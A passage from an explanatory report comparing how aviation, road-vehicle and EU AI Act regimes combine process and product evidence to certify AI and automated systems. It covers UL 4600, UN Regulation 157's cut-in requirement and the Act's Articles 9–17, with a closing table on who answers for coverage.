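Settling each case separately lets the FAA learn from real projects before it writes general rules. The FAA plans to use existing methods wherever they work, begin with less critical functions, and treat models that have finished learning differently from those that continue to learn. But applicants have less certainty at the start of a project, and one company's agreement may not help another with a different product. Manufacturers that want to sell in Europe must also satisfy EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make some applications uneconomic.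 *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that the leaders of the two agencies would regularly review progress on certification and flight deck automation.

### Road vehicles

Car makers combine process and property evidence differently. ISO 26262, examined earlier, mainly prescribes a development process whose rigour depends on risk. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case instead. The developer must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor examines the argument. UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards, arguments and pitfalls that the developer must consider, but sets no general pass mark for the vehicle. The lists are a memory aid, so they can help with coverage even if they are incomplete.

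Under the UN rules on automated driving, which many countries use for vehicle approval, an authority or its technical service audits how the manufacturer manages safety, examines a safety case for the vehicle, and checks the vehicle's behaviour in tests. The audit is evidence about the process, and the tests are evidence about the product. The safety case has to include an argument that the two are enough together, because no set of tests can include every traffic situation.

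Some of the requirements are very precise. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. If a slower vehicle cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is greater than:

v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for a delay before braking takes effect. If the car is 10 metres per second faster than the vehicle cutting in, the result is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

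A tester can check this property directly, but it covers only one kind of manoeuvre. For situations that engineers cannot define so concretely, Regulation No. 157 also requires that the system not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. This requirement covers far more situations, but someone has to decide what was foreseeable.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to many industries and separates requirements for high-risk AI systems from duties on the companies that provide them. The system requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale.

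The first group mixes requirements for the product with requirements for the process, though it is usually described as product requirements. Article 15 requires properties of the system, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 9 requires a process, in which the provider keeps identifying and reducing risks throughout the system's life. Article 10 covers both how people manage the data and what qualities the data should have. A provider with excellent procedures under Article 17 could still have a system too inaccurate to satisfy Article 15.

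Harmonised standards describe how engineers can meet these general requirements. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, an AI system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet only those legal requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows a harmonised standard for quality management would be presumed to comply with Article 17, but it would still have to show by other means that its system is accurate enough for Article 15.

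A harmonised standard normally includes an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption of conformity covers. The annex cannot show whether those requirements cover everything needed for safety. Legislators are responsible for that, while the provider must look for risks specific to its own system under Article 9.

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament (2026) voted in June on the Digital Omnibus, which amends both the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. It postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

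Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) into account when it makes rules for those industries, which is why EASA's rulemaking task responds to that section. The Commission does not have to do the same for the quality management duty in Article 17, because that article is in Section 3. Aviation already has its own rules for approving the organisations that design aircraft.

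### Who answers for coverage?

The regimes differ in how they divide evidence between process and product, and in who has to notice when something is missing.

| Regime | Judged by process | Judged by property | Who answers for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Data management, training, implementation | Performance, generalisation, stability and robustness | EASA for the objectives; the applicant's experts for the operational design domain |
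| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Lifecycle of the machine-learning constituent | Performance of the model against its requirements | The joint committee, and any authority that accepts the standard |
| FAA projects | Existing standards where they still work | Requirements based on the six characteristics | The applicant and the FAA, for each project |
| ISO 26262 | Safety activities matched to risk | Test results and limits on hardware failures | The committee for the activities; the manufacturer for the hazards |
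| UL 4600 | Development and safety management, as part of the case | Claims about the vehicle in the safety case | The developer, with an independent assessor |
| UN rules | Audit of the manufacturer | Claims in the safety case, and tests of the vehicle | The manufacturer, with the approval authority |
| EU AI Act | Risk management and quality management | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and other system requirements | Legislators for the requirements; the provider for risks and for gaps in the standards |

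When a committee writes the list, many experts examine it, but they have to anticipate products they have not seen. An applicant knows its own product much better but has a commercial interest in judging the list complete. Aviation authorities can correct an omission by either one by adding a special condition for a particular design, but only if they notice the omission before the product enters service. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B limits the harm if they do not.
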